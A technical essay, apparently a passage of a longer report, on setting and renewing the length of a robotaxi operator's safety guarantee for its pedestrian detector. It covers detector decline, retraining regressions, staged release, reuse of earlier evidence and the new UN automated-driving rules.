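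According to the scores, crashes differ from ordinary driving on these measures. Some of that difference may come from the crash itself, since two vehicles about to collide are necessarily close together. A measure can therefore identify a crash in progress very well but give no warning a month ahead.

An AUC also does not depend on how rare crashes are, and Salako and Muhammad warn that it can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, and a headway threshold flags 80% of those stretches and 20% of the rest, then about 1 in 25,000 flagged stretches ends in a crash. That is four times the average risk, which is useful for choosing recordings to review, but almost every alarm is still false.

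SHRP2 recorded human drivers. A robotaxi may react faster than they do and so follow safely at a distance that would be risky for a person. It may also keep a safe distance from the car ahead but fail to detect someone stepping off the kerb. If engineers tune the planner to keep longer gaps, the headway indicator improves even if pedestrians are no safer.

To test whether an indicator predicts risk, the operator could calculate it for each district in one month and compare it with that district's crashes in the following months, keeping the software unchanged throughout. At one injury in 20 months, this fleet would have far too few crashes for the comparison. The operator would have to pool its records with other operators' or test only whether the indicator predicts the next month's late detections.

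## Choosing the length of the window

The robotaxi operator has so far used a three-month window without justifying that length. A window should end before any of four things happens: the detector's slow decline uses up the margin, the supporting evidence runs out, the fleet meets an untested condition, or the operator changes the system or the service. The operator estimates a date for each and ends the window before the earliest one.

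### The shortest of four limits

The test supports an upper bound of 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters, and the limit is 10, so the margin is 5. Suppose back-testing suggests that the rate rises by 0.5 per 10,000 a month. (In the earlier back-test, ageing added at most a third of that, and the margin would have lasted more than two years.) The margin now lasts ten months, but the operator also needs time to notice the rise and act on it:

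window = margin / monthly rise − time to detect − time to respond

window = 5 / 0.5 − 1.2 − 1 = 7.8 months

Auditing 24,000 encounters takes 1.2 months. The month for the response covers finding the cause and then restricting the service or correcting the detector. At 7.8 months the forecast rate is 8.9 per 10,000, which leaves 1.1 per 10,000 for the rise during detection and response. This is a little optimistic, because the audit has a 90% chance of raising an alarm when the rate is 10 per 10,000, but about a five-in-six chance if it starts at 7.8 months.

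The formula keeps the rate within the limit at every moment. A guarantee about the average would be much looser, since a rate that starts at 5 and rises by 0.5 a month averages 10 over 20 months but reaches 15 by the end.

The other three limits are dates the operator can look up. The operator's back-test followed detectors for 12 months after their training data ended, and validation took three months, so the evidence covers the first nine months after launch. For a promise that no death will occur, the confidence horizon sets this limit instead. The detector has never been tested in winter, which begins in month 5. The operator plans to fit new cameras in month 10.

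| Limit | Rate rises by 0.5 per 10,000 a month | Rate rises by 1 per 10,000 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decline, less detection and response | 7.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Period that the back-test covers | 9 months | 9 months |
| First untested winter | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| New cameras | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| Resulting window | Until winter begins in month 5 | 2.8 months |

Doubling the rate of decline cuts the first limit by almost two-thirds, because detection and response still take 2.2 months. At a rise of about 2.3 per 10,000 a month, that limit falls to zero. The operator's three-month window is acceptable at the original rate but slightly too long at the doubled rate. If the operator released new software every two months, the next release would set the shortest limit at both rates.

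The operator can remove the winter limit by testing. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* examines how detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes perform in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and whether their confidence scores stay reliable. The operator could run a similar test on recordings from a colder city, if the cameras and streets are similar enough.

Otherwise it can exclude winter from the domain, which extends the window to 7.8 months. It has to define winter by something that a vehicle or dispatcher can observe, such as snow on the road. That definition keeps the taxis out of snow, but they will still encounter pedestrians in dark coats at five in the afternoon. Excluding the whole season avoids both, but the fleet stands idle for the rest of the window and collects no winter data, so the following winter is untested too.

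### How far to trust the estimate of decline

Drug manufacturers solve a similar problem when they set a shelf life. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004) recommends fitting a line to the measurements and ending the shelf life no later than the point where the 95% confidence limit, rather than the line itself, reaches the acceptable value. In one example, a manufacturer has 12 months of data on an impurity that must stay at or below 1.4%. The upper confidence limit reaches 1.4% at 31 months, which supports the proposed shelf life of 24 months.

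For the robotaxi, 0.5 per 10,000 a month is only the central estimate. If its upper 95% limit is 1, the operator should use the second column of the table and promise 2.8 months.

The FDA guidance also limits extrapolation. Even with good supporting data, a shelf life can be at most twice as long as the period the data cover, and at most 12 months longer. The manufacturer must then confirm it with new measurements, because the old data cannot show whether the trend continues. Operators have reason to be stricter. A medicine's label fixes its storage conditions, and manufacturers can speed up its ageing by testing it in harsher ones. Operators can neither hold a city's streets fixed nor speed up the changes in them for a test.

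A favorable starting measurement can also make the period too long. The guidance warns of this when test batches contain more of the drug than the label states. The operator would make the same mistake by starting from the observed rate of 2.9 per 10,000 instead of the upper bound of 5, which would lengthen the window from 7.8 months to 12.

The operator also cannot use the same margin for both longer nights and decline. If it reserves 1.25 per 10,000 for longer nights, as in the earlier calculation with a 40% night share, only 3.75 per 10,000 remains for decline. That remainder would be used up in 7.5 months, which gives a window of 5.3 months.

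Under the guidance, the manufacturer assesses each property of the drug separately, and the one that fails first limits the shelf life. This rule creates a problem for the robotaxi, which has a separate limit for children. Even if the operator audits every encounter with a child, detecting a doubled rate takes a year. With the same margin and decline as for pedestrians in general, the formula gives 10 − 12 − 1, or minus three months. Road audits therefore can't support any window for children at these rates. The operator needs a larger margin or regular staged tests with child-sized dummies.

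### Calendar time and exposure

A window set in calendar time can be misleading if the fleet grows. If the operator doubles the fleet on the first day, it has 600,000 encounters in three months instead of 300,000. A detector exactly at the limit is then late 600 times instead of 300, and the expected number of injury collisions rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The rate per encounter hasn't changed, but the operator made its promise for a smaller fleet, and twice as many people are now at risk.

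A window measured in exposure, by contrast, can last too long when the fleet drives less. Suppose the operator parks 150 of its 200 taxis. The other 50 have 25,000 encounters a month, so a window of 300,000 encounters lasts a year. By then the rate has risen from 5 to 11 per 10,000, and the fleet has driven through a winter that testing did not cover. If the operator parks every taxi, the window never ends, however much the city changes.

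Laboratories face the same choice when they decide how often to recalibrate instruments. The international bodies for laboratory accreditation (ILAC) and legal metrology (OIML) published *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* in 2007 and a new edition in 2022. The 2007 edition describes intervals in hours of use for instruments that wear out, such as length gauges, and advises against them for instruments that drift even when unused. A detector is subject to both kinds of change, because grit scratches its lenses as the taxi drives, and new vehicles and fashions appear even when the taxi is parked.

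The operator should therefore keep both limits, 300,000 encounters and three months, and end the window at whichever comes first, as in the complete promise at the start. A fleet of 400 taxis reaches 300,000 encounters in six weeks, while a fleet of 50 reaches the three-month limit first. But the operator can't know the expiry date in advance. ILAC and OIML also mention this as a problem for laboratories that have to plan their work.

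Shrinking the fleet also slows detection. Twenty taxis have 10,000 encounters a month, so 24,000 audits take at least 2.4 months instead of 1.2. That shortens the first limit from 7.8 months to 6.6.

### Fixed and rolling windows

A fixed window ends on its stated date, and the operator has to make a new claim to continue. With a rolling window, the operator reviews its indicators every month and, if they are still acceptable, extends the promise to three months from that day.

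Rolling windows fit how UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, treats a safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard requires developers to use these indicators to check continuously that the case is still valid, and to act when an indicator crosses its threshold. But the paper finds that developers often don't state why a given indicator contributes to safety. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose linking each measurement to the risk assessment behind the safety case, so that engineers can revise the estimated risk as data arrive. Their example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously.

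New data can lengthen the window. Suppose that after four months the operator has audited 80,000 encounters and found 31 late detections. The 95% upper bound on the average rate is 5.2 per 10,000. This average reflects the rate at the midpoint of the four months, so the operator adds two months of decline, which raises the bound on the current rate to 6.2. The remaining margin of 3.8 allows about 5.3 more months, which moves the first limit from 7.8 to about 9.3 months after launch.

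Renewing the promise based on the indicators is risky because they describe past months, while the promise covers future ones. If the operator renews after three good months, the promise extends to month 6, which includes untested winter conditions. The operator therefore has to recalculate all four limits at every renewal. In this example, it can't extend the promise beyond the start of winter, so the time remaining shrinks from month 2 onwards.

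Comparing each month only with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. A rise of 0.5 late detections per 10,000 encounters adds only one to a monthly audit of 20,000, which is too small a change to notice. The operator should compare every month with the original bound.

Laboratories use a version of the rolling window. A portable device checks an instrument's critical values every day, and the instrument goes back for full calibration only if it fails this check. ILAC and OIML point out that the instrument may be failing on a value the device doesn't measure, and that the device itself may drift. A fleet's indicators can fail in the same ways, for instance if they don't separate children from adults or if the reviewers become less careful.

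A fixed window prevents the guarantee from being renewed indefinitely on weak indicators, but its end date can give false comfort. If the detector fails in the second week of a twelve-week window, the guarantee is worthless for the remaining ten. Both fixed and renewable windows require monitoring. The best arrangement combines monthly checks with a final date on which the guarantee lapses unless the operator justifies it again from the beginning.

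The length can also change from one window to the next. In the "staircase" method, laboratories lengthen the next interval if the instrument's error is within, say, 80% of the permitted maximum, and shorten it if the error exceeds the maximum. For the robotaxi, 80% of the limit is 8 late detections per 10,000. The guidelines warn against taking the method to extremes, because a laboratory that discovers a fault after a long interval may have to withdraw many certificates. They also advise against a fixed interval that nobody reviews.

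For a promise of no deaths, Bishop and colleagues note that an operator can instead keep the period constant and grow more confident as months pass without a death. In the earlier example, with a prior probability of 0.82, three months without a death gave 95% confidence that the next three would also have none. After fifteen months without a death, confidence in the next three rises to 98.6%.

### Short windows, long windows and the cost of renewal

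A shorter window leaves less time for performance to decline. If a detector's error rate starts at 5 per 10,000 and rises by 0.5 per 10,000 each month, it reaches 6.5 per 10,000 after three months and 9.5 after nine.

Evidence accumulates over short windows as fast as over a long one if the operator keeps its records at each renewal and the detector, the vehicle and the conditions stay comparable. This weakens the usual argument for long windows, which is that measuring rare errors takes a lot of exposure. The detector's limit is one injury collision per million encounters, so the operator needs 3 million injury-free encounters to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it. That takes 30 months, which can be spread over ten windows. The count has to restart when the operator replaces the detector, so the need for exposure is a stronger reason to keep a good detector for longer than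 to guarantee it for longer at a time.

A longer window requires fewer renewals, which saves reviewers' and engineers' time and reduces false alarms. If each renewal independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good detector, the chance of at least one wrong rejection in a year is 19% with quarterly renewals and 46% with monthly ones.

When renewal includes retraining, the operator can weigh the cost against the errors avoided. Suppose that retraining and revalidating the detector costs as much as the operator would pay to avoid 90 late detections. Each month of age adds 5 late detections a month across the fleet. If the operator retrains every *m* months, the average age is *m*/2, so:

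monthly cost = 90 / m + 5 × m / 2

This is lowest at m = √(2 × 90 / 5) = 6 months. If retraining cost as much as 250 late detections, the cheapest interval would be 10 months. That interval could not be used because it exceeds the decline limit of 7.8 months, and costs can only justify making the window shorter than the safety limits allow.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, derive an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile over T periods:

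number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and L is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. For the robotaxi over 12 months, α is 90/100,000 and L is 0.5/10,000, so the operator should retrain at most seven times a year. This limit rules out monthly retraining but is much looser than the six-month answer, which assumes a steady decline.

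Regol and colleagues also propose forecasting how current and future models will perform, estimating the uncertainty of each forecast, and retraining when the forecast gain justifies the cost. Their method beat existing methods on seven classification datasets, none of them about driving. They found that methods that respond to every detected shift retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

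Loan records show what an operator might gain or lose by retraining only when needed. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans to compare ways of maintaining a default-prediction model over nine years. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the model averaged 0.608 when never updated and 0.661 when retrained every year. Under a third policy, they intervened only when the data and the model's performance crossed set thresholds. With one retraining and two recalibrations (adjustments to the predicted probabilities), the model averaged 0.641, achieving about three-fifths of the gain from yearly retraining.

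The comparison is biased towards the third policy, because the researchers chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it. They also found that recalibrating the model every year on the previous year's data made its performance less stable than leaving it alone. An operator that resets its detector's confidence threshold every month could likewise be reacting to random variation.

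### Sudden changes

An average decline of 0.5 per 10,000 a month can come from a steady rise in the detector's rate, or from a rate that stays at 5 and then jumps by 6, once a year on average. The annual average is the same in both cases, but the jump takes the rate to 11 and breaks the limit on the day it happens. The formula's 7.8 months is then meaningless, because the formula assumes that the margin runs out gradually.

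If such jumps arrive at random, a window of 7.8 months has a 48% chance of containing at least one, and a three-month window has a 22% chance. The shorter guarantee is more likely to hold, but people on the street gain little from it if the operator renews it four times a year, because the fleet is still exposed to every jump. After each jump, the audits need about 0.9 months to detect the change and the operator needs a month to respond. The fleet has about 110 extra late detections in that time, and only detecting the change or responding to it faster reduces that number.

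Back-testing may give no warning of jumps either, because even if they happen once a year on average, two years of records have a 14% chance of containing none. The records also can't cover software released later, such as Waymo's faulty August 2025 release. The operator therefore needs a list of events that end the window immediately, including a faulty release, a major power cut and a new traffic law.

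### What developers and standards bodies publish

Waymo has described how it approves a release, but not how long an approval lasts. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company reviews each new combination of hardware and software against twelve criteria before deployment, including predicted collision rates, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and the monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety board then decides whether to approve the release and under what conditions.

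Some of those conditions work like a guarantee window. The board introduces the release in phases, sets a maximum mileage for the fleet, and divides that mileage among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one. The mileage limit is a window measured in miles driven, meant to limit the total risk while the release is new. Waymo also monitors the fleet continuously and can suspend all or part of the service. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a deployment and restricted an active one.

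The paper gives no expiry date, review interval, retraining interval or mileage figure, and it leaves out the numerical targets for the criteria. An outsider can tell that an approval applies to one release, but not whether Waymo would review a release that stayed in service unchanged for a year.

A change to the service can also prompt a review. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked California's public utilities regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan, dated January 2026, because the state's motor vehicle department had approved a larger ODD the previous November. The operator's fourth limit requires much the same response to an expansion.

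Standards for automated vehicles also address maintaining the safety case. According to the scope of UL 4600 on GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards, the safety case has to consider updates, changes to the environment, new types of object and changes in behaviour. BSI's *PAS 1881:2026 Assuring the Operational Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British specification for tests and trials, covers both developing and maintaining a safety case. An operator that follows these standards still has to justify the length of its own window. Publishing the four limits with the data behind them would let others check that length.

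## Renewing, restricting or withdrawing the guarantee

When the guarantee period ends or an indicator crosses its threshold, the robotaxi operator can renew the guarantee, narrow the operating domain, return to an earlier release, update the detector or stop the fleet. The fastest responses don't fix the detector, so the operator will often restrict the service on the day of the alarm and correct the detector later.

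| Response | Evidence the operator needs | Rough time to take effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Indicators within their thresholds, and support for the conditions of the next window | None, if the operator prepares before the window ends |
| Narrow the domain | Errors concentrated in a condition that a vehicle or dispatcher can recognise, and an acceptable rate elsewhere | Minutes to a day |
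| Roll back | An earlier release whose guarantee is still valid and which works with the current cameras and maps | Hours to days |
| Update | A known cause, new tests of the whole detector, and a staged release | Weeks to months |
| Stop the fleet | A credible sign of serious harm that the operator can't confine to one condition | Minutes, plus the time to park safely |

Suppose the audit finds 24 late detections in 24,000 encounters, twice the expected number, and 14 of them were in the 2,400 encounters in rain. The other 10 were in the 21,600 dry encounters, which gives a 95% upper bound of 16.96 / 21,600, or 7.9 per 10,000, within the limit of 10. The operator can keep the taxis driving in dry weather and withdraw them when rain begins. But it chose rain after looking at the data, and if it checks enough conditions, one will look bad by chance. It should treat the 7.9 as provisional until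 new audits of dry encounters confirm it.

### How fast operators have responded

California's rules let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. According to NHTSA, Waymo introduced stricter weather limits and new maps as interim restrictions on the day of the April 2026 flood incident, and the permanent remedy is still under development. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* notes that Waymo could act at once because it owns the vehicles.

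A software update takes longer than a restriction on operation. In the school bus case, Waymo's safety committee decided on 30 October 2025 to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November. NHTSA lists citations up to 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at the times the Austin school district had requested and whether it had a software fix. A restriction protects children during the weeks that a fix takes.

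Rolling back to the release before August would have removed the change that caused the behaviour, but it would also have brought back any faults the August release had corrected. The operator therefore needs a valid guarantee for the older version.

An operator that lifts a restriction is making a new claim about how its vehicles perform in the conditions they re-enter. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026, began updating its software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. California banned Waymo from freeways in November, after three of its vehicles entered a construction closure near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its vehicles can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other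 roadway situations. Evidence covering only the sites of earlier failures would therefore not be enough.

A regulator can also withdraw permission altogether. Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California Assembly document.

### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

Retraining can change a detector's output on any image, including those it used to handle correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. These can occur even when average accuracy improves.

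Suppose the old detector is late in 50 of a month's 100,000 encounters and the new one in 40. The new detector may have fixed 10 cases and added none, or fixed 45 and added 35. The rate of late detections is the same either way, but in the second case 35 of the 40 happen where the old detector was on time. The operator's records of difficult situations are then a poor guide, and so is its estimate that 1 in 1,000 late detections injures someone, because the added late detections may happen on faster roads. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the same problem with two updates that change accuracy equally, but one makes 1 in 10 cases newly wrong and the other 3 in 10.

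An average score can be badly misleading. In a test of robot navigation, *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) compared a released model with a version that had been trained further. In one family of scenarios, the released model stopped at all 15 blocked gaps but passed through only 11 of the 35 gaps that were wide enough. The retrained model passed through all 35 but also drove into all 15 blocked ones. The mean score still rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so an engineer who looked only at the mean would have approved the retrained model.

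Driving models show smaller losses of the same kind. In *LaWanle* (2026), training on examples of recovery helped a model regain its path after 22 or 23 of 27 artificial pushes, while the comparison model recovered from 14. But the trained model's overall score in the same simulator fell by 0.020, with an interval from almost zero to 0.041. Repeated updates can also undo earlier gains. One baseline in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reached a driving score of 79.51 after four rounds of retraining, then fell to 76.17 after the fifth.

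Engineers can't find all the new errors by retesting only the cases where the old model had low confidence. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six updates of language models and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers became wrong, and that the link was weaker on harder tasks. Detectors may differ from language models, but the operator would need evidence of that before skipping the cases where the old detector was confident.

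### Regression tests, shadow operation and staged release

A regression test checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. With ordinary software, engineers can often test only the parts that a change affects. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that this doesn't work for autonomous systems because the effects of a change spread beyond the part that was changed. But testing everything takes a long time. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) considered five updates to a car's cruise control and lane keeping, which could combine into 11 new configurations. The full suite of 224 tests took 59 hours of simulation, so testing every configuration would take 649 hours, or 27 days on one machine. The paper therefore looks for an order of tests that reveals failures early.

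The tests should also cover variations on known failures. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method that extracts the root cause of a failure found in simulation and generates scenarios that vary the circumstances. After an update, engineers rerun these scenarios to see whether the cause persists, weakens or disappears. For the freeway closures, the scenarios might vary the spacing of the cones and the position of the signs, to reveal whether a fix works at only one site.

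Engineers can look for undiscovered failures by searching for scenarios in which the old and new versions behave most differently. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) does this using rules about how behaviour should change between related scenarios. For example, a rule might require a vehicle to pass no closer to a pedestrian in rain than in dry weather. The search finds scenarios where one version breaks a rule more severely than the other.

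Regression tests don't measure how often errors will occur on the road. The operator's original 34,000 test encounters can't measure this either if engineers trained the new detector on the 10 late detections among them. The operator can collect a fresh sample through shadow operation, in which the new detector processes the taxis' live images but the old one still controls the vehicles. The fleet has 3,300 relevant encounters a day, so it collects another 34,000 in about ten days without exposing anyone to the new detector's errors. Auditing them takes longer because reviewers can check only 20,000 a month.

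Shadow operation works less well for a planner, because the recordings show only how people reacted to the old planner. Engineers have to test the new one in simulation or let it drive.

In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a few vehicles first. Ten taxis have about 1,170 encounters in a week. A detector that is late in 1 of 100 encounters would be late about 12 times, which reviewers would notice immediately. A detector at the limit of 10 per 10,000 would be late about once, but a good detector might be too. Distinguishing a rate of 10 per 10,000 from 5 per 10,000 takes 24,000 audited encounters, so a second stage with 50 taxis has to last 1.2 months at the current audit capacity.

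"Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems" (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) recommends a phased rollout because the full effect of a change to a learned component is hard to determine in advance. Several versions may then be on the road at once, so the operator has to check that they interact safely. The operator also has to count errors separately for each version, because a high error rate in 10 taxis running a bad version will be hard to see in a total that includes 190 taxis running a good one.

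A small rollout stage reveals only the faults that its driving triggers. Waymo used its August 2025 release more narrowly for weeks before deploying it widely, with no known warning of the school bus violations. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo also introduced freeway rides gradually, starting in November 2025 with riders who had opted in to new features. The construction-zone events in the recall began five months later. The operator should therefore choose the conditions for each stage as well as its size, and include school hours, rain and roadworks.

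### Reusing evidence after a change

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a way for an operator to count part of its old driving record after a change. Discarding the record would lose relevant evidence, while counting it in full would assume that the change did no harm. They apply conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to an unchanged vehicle as the season in its city changes from winter to summer.

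Their invented example starts from three beliefs:

- The assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure in winter is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
- The assessor has the same confidence in the same figure for summer.
- The assessor is 90% confident that the chance of failure in summer is no higher than in winter.

The claim to support is that the chance of failure in summer is at most 1 in 1,000. According to the paper, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

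The reason for this steep discount is clear from the least favourable beliefs that satisfy all three constraints:

| Share of belief | Chance of failure in winter | Chance of failure in summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Very high | 1 in 10,000 |

A clean winter record rules out the last row and makes the third much less likely. It can't count against the second row, a vehicle that is perfect in winter but unacceptable in summer. After 1,000 clean winter scenarios, the weights of the first three rows are 0.633, 0.100 and 0.037, so the confidence in the summer claim is:

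0.633 / (0.633 + 0.100 + 0.037) ≈ 0.82

By this calculation, the winter record is equivalent to about 160 summer scenarios, which is close to the paper's 120. The paper also reports that, with 200 clean summer scenarios added, confidence rises from 0.844 without any winter record to 0.899 with 1,000 winter scenarios. The second figure can't be the worst case, because the beliefs in the table give 0.847 for the same scenarios. The paper omits its proof, and an operator should recalculate the figures before relying on them.

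The saving is modest either way. To go from 80% to 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 1,730 summer scenarios without a failure, and the winter record reduces that to about 1,600. Like the basic form of CBI, the method requires a record without failures, so the robotaxi operator could use it for deaths but not for late detections.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the vehicle for future work, but an earlier version of the method covers them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an update to software that has driven 69 million miles without a death, as in the earlier CBI example. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, the updated software needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million more.

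The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed for the original software. Zhao and colleagues explain that there was a direct prior belief that the original was safe, but only a weaker belief that the update is no worse. They also found that too much old evidence can reduce confidence, because an extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, which makes it more likely that the new one is worse. The same happens in the seasonal example, where the benefit peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios. After 10,000, confidence in the summer claim falls to 0.72, below the assessor's initial 0.80.

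### Where the 90% comes from

The result depends heavily on the assessor's confidence that the new conditions are no worse. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 clean winter scenarios and no summer ones.

| Confidence that summer is no worse | Confidence in the summer claim | Summer scenarios replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.91 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 890 |
| 95% | 0.87 | 530 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 160 |
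| 85% | 0.78 | None |

Below about 87.5%, the winter record is worth nothing, and few assessors could explain why they chose 90% rather than 85%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue for the 90% by assuming that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. This supports the direction of the belief but not the specific figure. Suppose the chance of failure is 20 per 10,000 in adverse scenarios and 2 per 10,000 in the rest. The overall rate is then 4.5 per 10,000 in winter and 3.6 in summer. But if something outside the adverse list, such as children playing in the street after school, raises the summer rate in the remaining scenarios from 2 to 3, the overall summer rate is also 4.5. The 90% has to depend on how unlikely such a rise is, which can't be estimated from weather statistics.

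An operator could support the number with a track record. If it had measured 29 comparable changes and none had made performance worse, it could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such changes are harmless, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Measuring 29 changes to summer conditions would take 29 years. Measuring 29 software releases would take almost five years at one release every two months, and a single release like Waymo's in August 2025 would invalidate the claim.

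Without such a record, the number comes from expert judgement. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) accepts expert judgement for modified systems in general, but warns that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data. The robot that drove into every blocked gap shows that a better average score is weak support for such a judgement about a retrained detector.

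The argument fails for a move from summer to winter. An assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter can be only about 10% sure of the reverse, unless the two are exactly equal. Zhao and colleagues show that the summer evidence then guarantees no confidence about winter if the assessor has no separate belief about it. If the assessor is 80% confident about winter for other reasons, the summer record doesn't raise that confidence, and the operator needs about 1,730 failure-free winter scenarios to reach 95%. The operator could instead try to justify a limit on how much worse winter is. For example, if it can justify the claim that failures are at most three times as likely in winter, evidence for a failure probability of 1 in 3,000 in summer supports 1 in 1,000 in winter.

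### Keeping the safety case current

A safety case written before release describes the system and conditions at that time. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance warn that it can quickly become obsolete. They propose storing the operating conditions, claims and evidence in a form that software can search. Engineers could then look up every claim that depends on, for example, a minimum level of light.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend identifying early in a change which evidence it will affect, so that engineers can collect replacements along the way. They also recommend regular reviews of incident reports to check whether assumptions about the frequency of hazards still hold. Recorded doubts about a claim stay in the case until evidence resolves them, and someone has to approve the updated case. For a retrained model, they expect regression tests to show the same performance as before. A new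 detector can match the old one's average performance and still fail in encounters that the old one handled, so the operator should also require a review of every such failure.

If an assumption fails, the operator follows its links to the claims that rest on it:

| What changes | Claims to reopen | What the operator can keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Night share rises above 40% | The average rate over the window | Separate rates for day and night |
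| Vehicle's delay rises from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds | The distance that defines a late detection, the measured rate, the injury estimate | The recordings, once reviewers recount them |
| 1 in 500 late detections injures, not 1 in 1,000 | The limit on late detections | The measured rate |
| Engineers retrain the detector | Every measured rate, the injury estimate | The vehicle's injury limit, and recordings not used in training |

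*Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) applies the same principle to statistical evidence. When a premise fails, only the claims that depend on it must be withdrawn, and direct observations remain usable. The paper also proves that accumulated evidence becomes weaker when it is moved to a newly chosen claim. Suppose an unsafe fleet has a 20% chance of a clean record in each of five cities. The chance of at least one clean record is 67%, so an operator that picks the cleanest city afterwards can't treat that city's record as an ordinary test.

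A small change in an assumption can end a guarantee even if the detector performs as before. If the delay rises to 0.8 seconds, a taxi at 30 mph needs 41 metres to stop comfortably instead of 37, so some detections that were timely are now late. If 1 in 500 late detections causes an injury, the limit on late detections falls from 10 to 5 per 10,000 encounters. That equals the upper bound from the operator's original test, so there is no margin for a decline in the detector's performance or for longer nights.

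## Checking the guarantee against regulations and standards

The first global rules on automated driving, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, require a manufacturer to manage safety systematically, argue in writing that its vehicle is safe, and report what happens on the road. These duties apply to the automated driving system (ADS) as a whole. The law seldom specifies how often a pedestrian detector may respond late, or how long a guarantee about it must hold. An assessor can use the duties to check the organisation behind a guarantee, but has to judge the guarantee's numbers separately.

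### Which rules have legal force

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the forum, WP.29, had adopted the rules. One of the two texts required further steps after the vote. According to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq, UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, for places such as the EU and Japan where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

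The United Nations notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, starting a six-month objection period. If no more than a fifth of the 1958 agreement's parties object by 30 January 2027, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force that day. It won't bind a party that objects, and a party can accept the text but decline to apply it from that date. As of early December 2026, the objection period is still open, so no authority can yet approve a vehicle under Regulation 185.

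GTR 26 has no direct legal force in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start writing all or part of a new GTR into its own law. A country that finds it can't do so sends WP.29 a written explanation. A company that cites GTR 26 in the safety case for an American fleet is therefore following it voluntarily.

### What a manufacturer has to show before release

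GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists three things that GTR 26 requires before release:

- a safety management system, meaning the organisation's processes for finding and controlling risk over the vehicle's life
- validation by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads
- a safety case showing that the system can do the whole driving task safely

An approval authority audits the management system and assesses the safety case. It may also run its own tests, but the draft left that choice to each country.

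The robotaxi operator's evidence fits this structure. The simulations that estimate how many late detections injure someone are virtual tests, and the staged crossings with child-sized dummies are track tests. The 34,000 recorded encounters come from real roads. The upper bound of 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters supports one claim in the safety case. But the operator could satisfy the structure with a much looser bound if it persuaded the authority that the vehicle was still safe.

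According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The rules hold the vehicle to the standard of a competent and careful human driver but do not quantify it.

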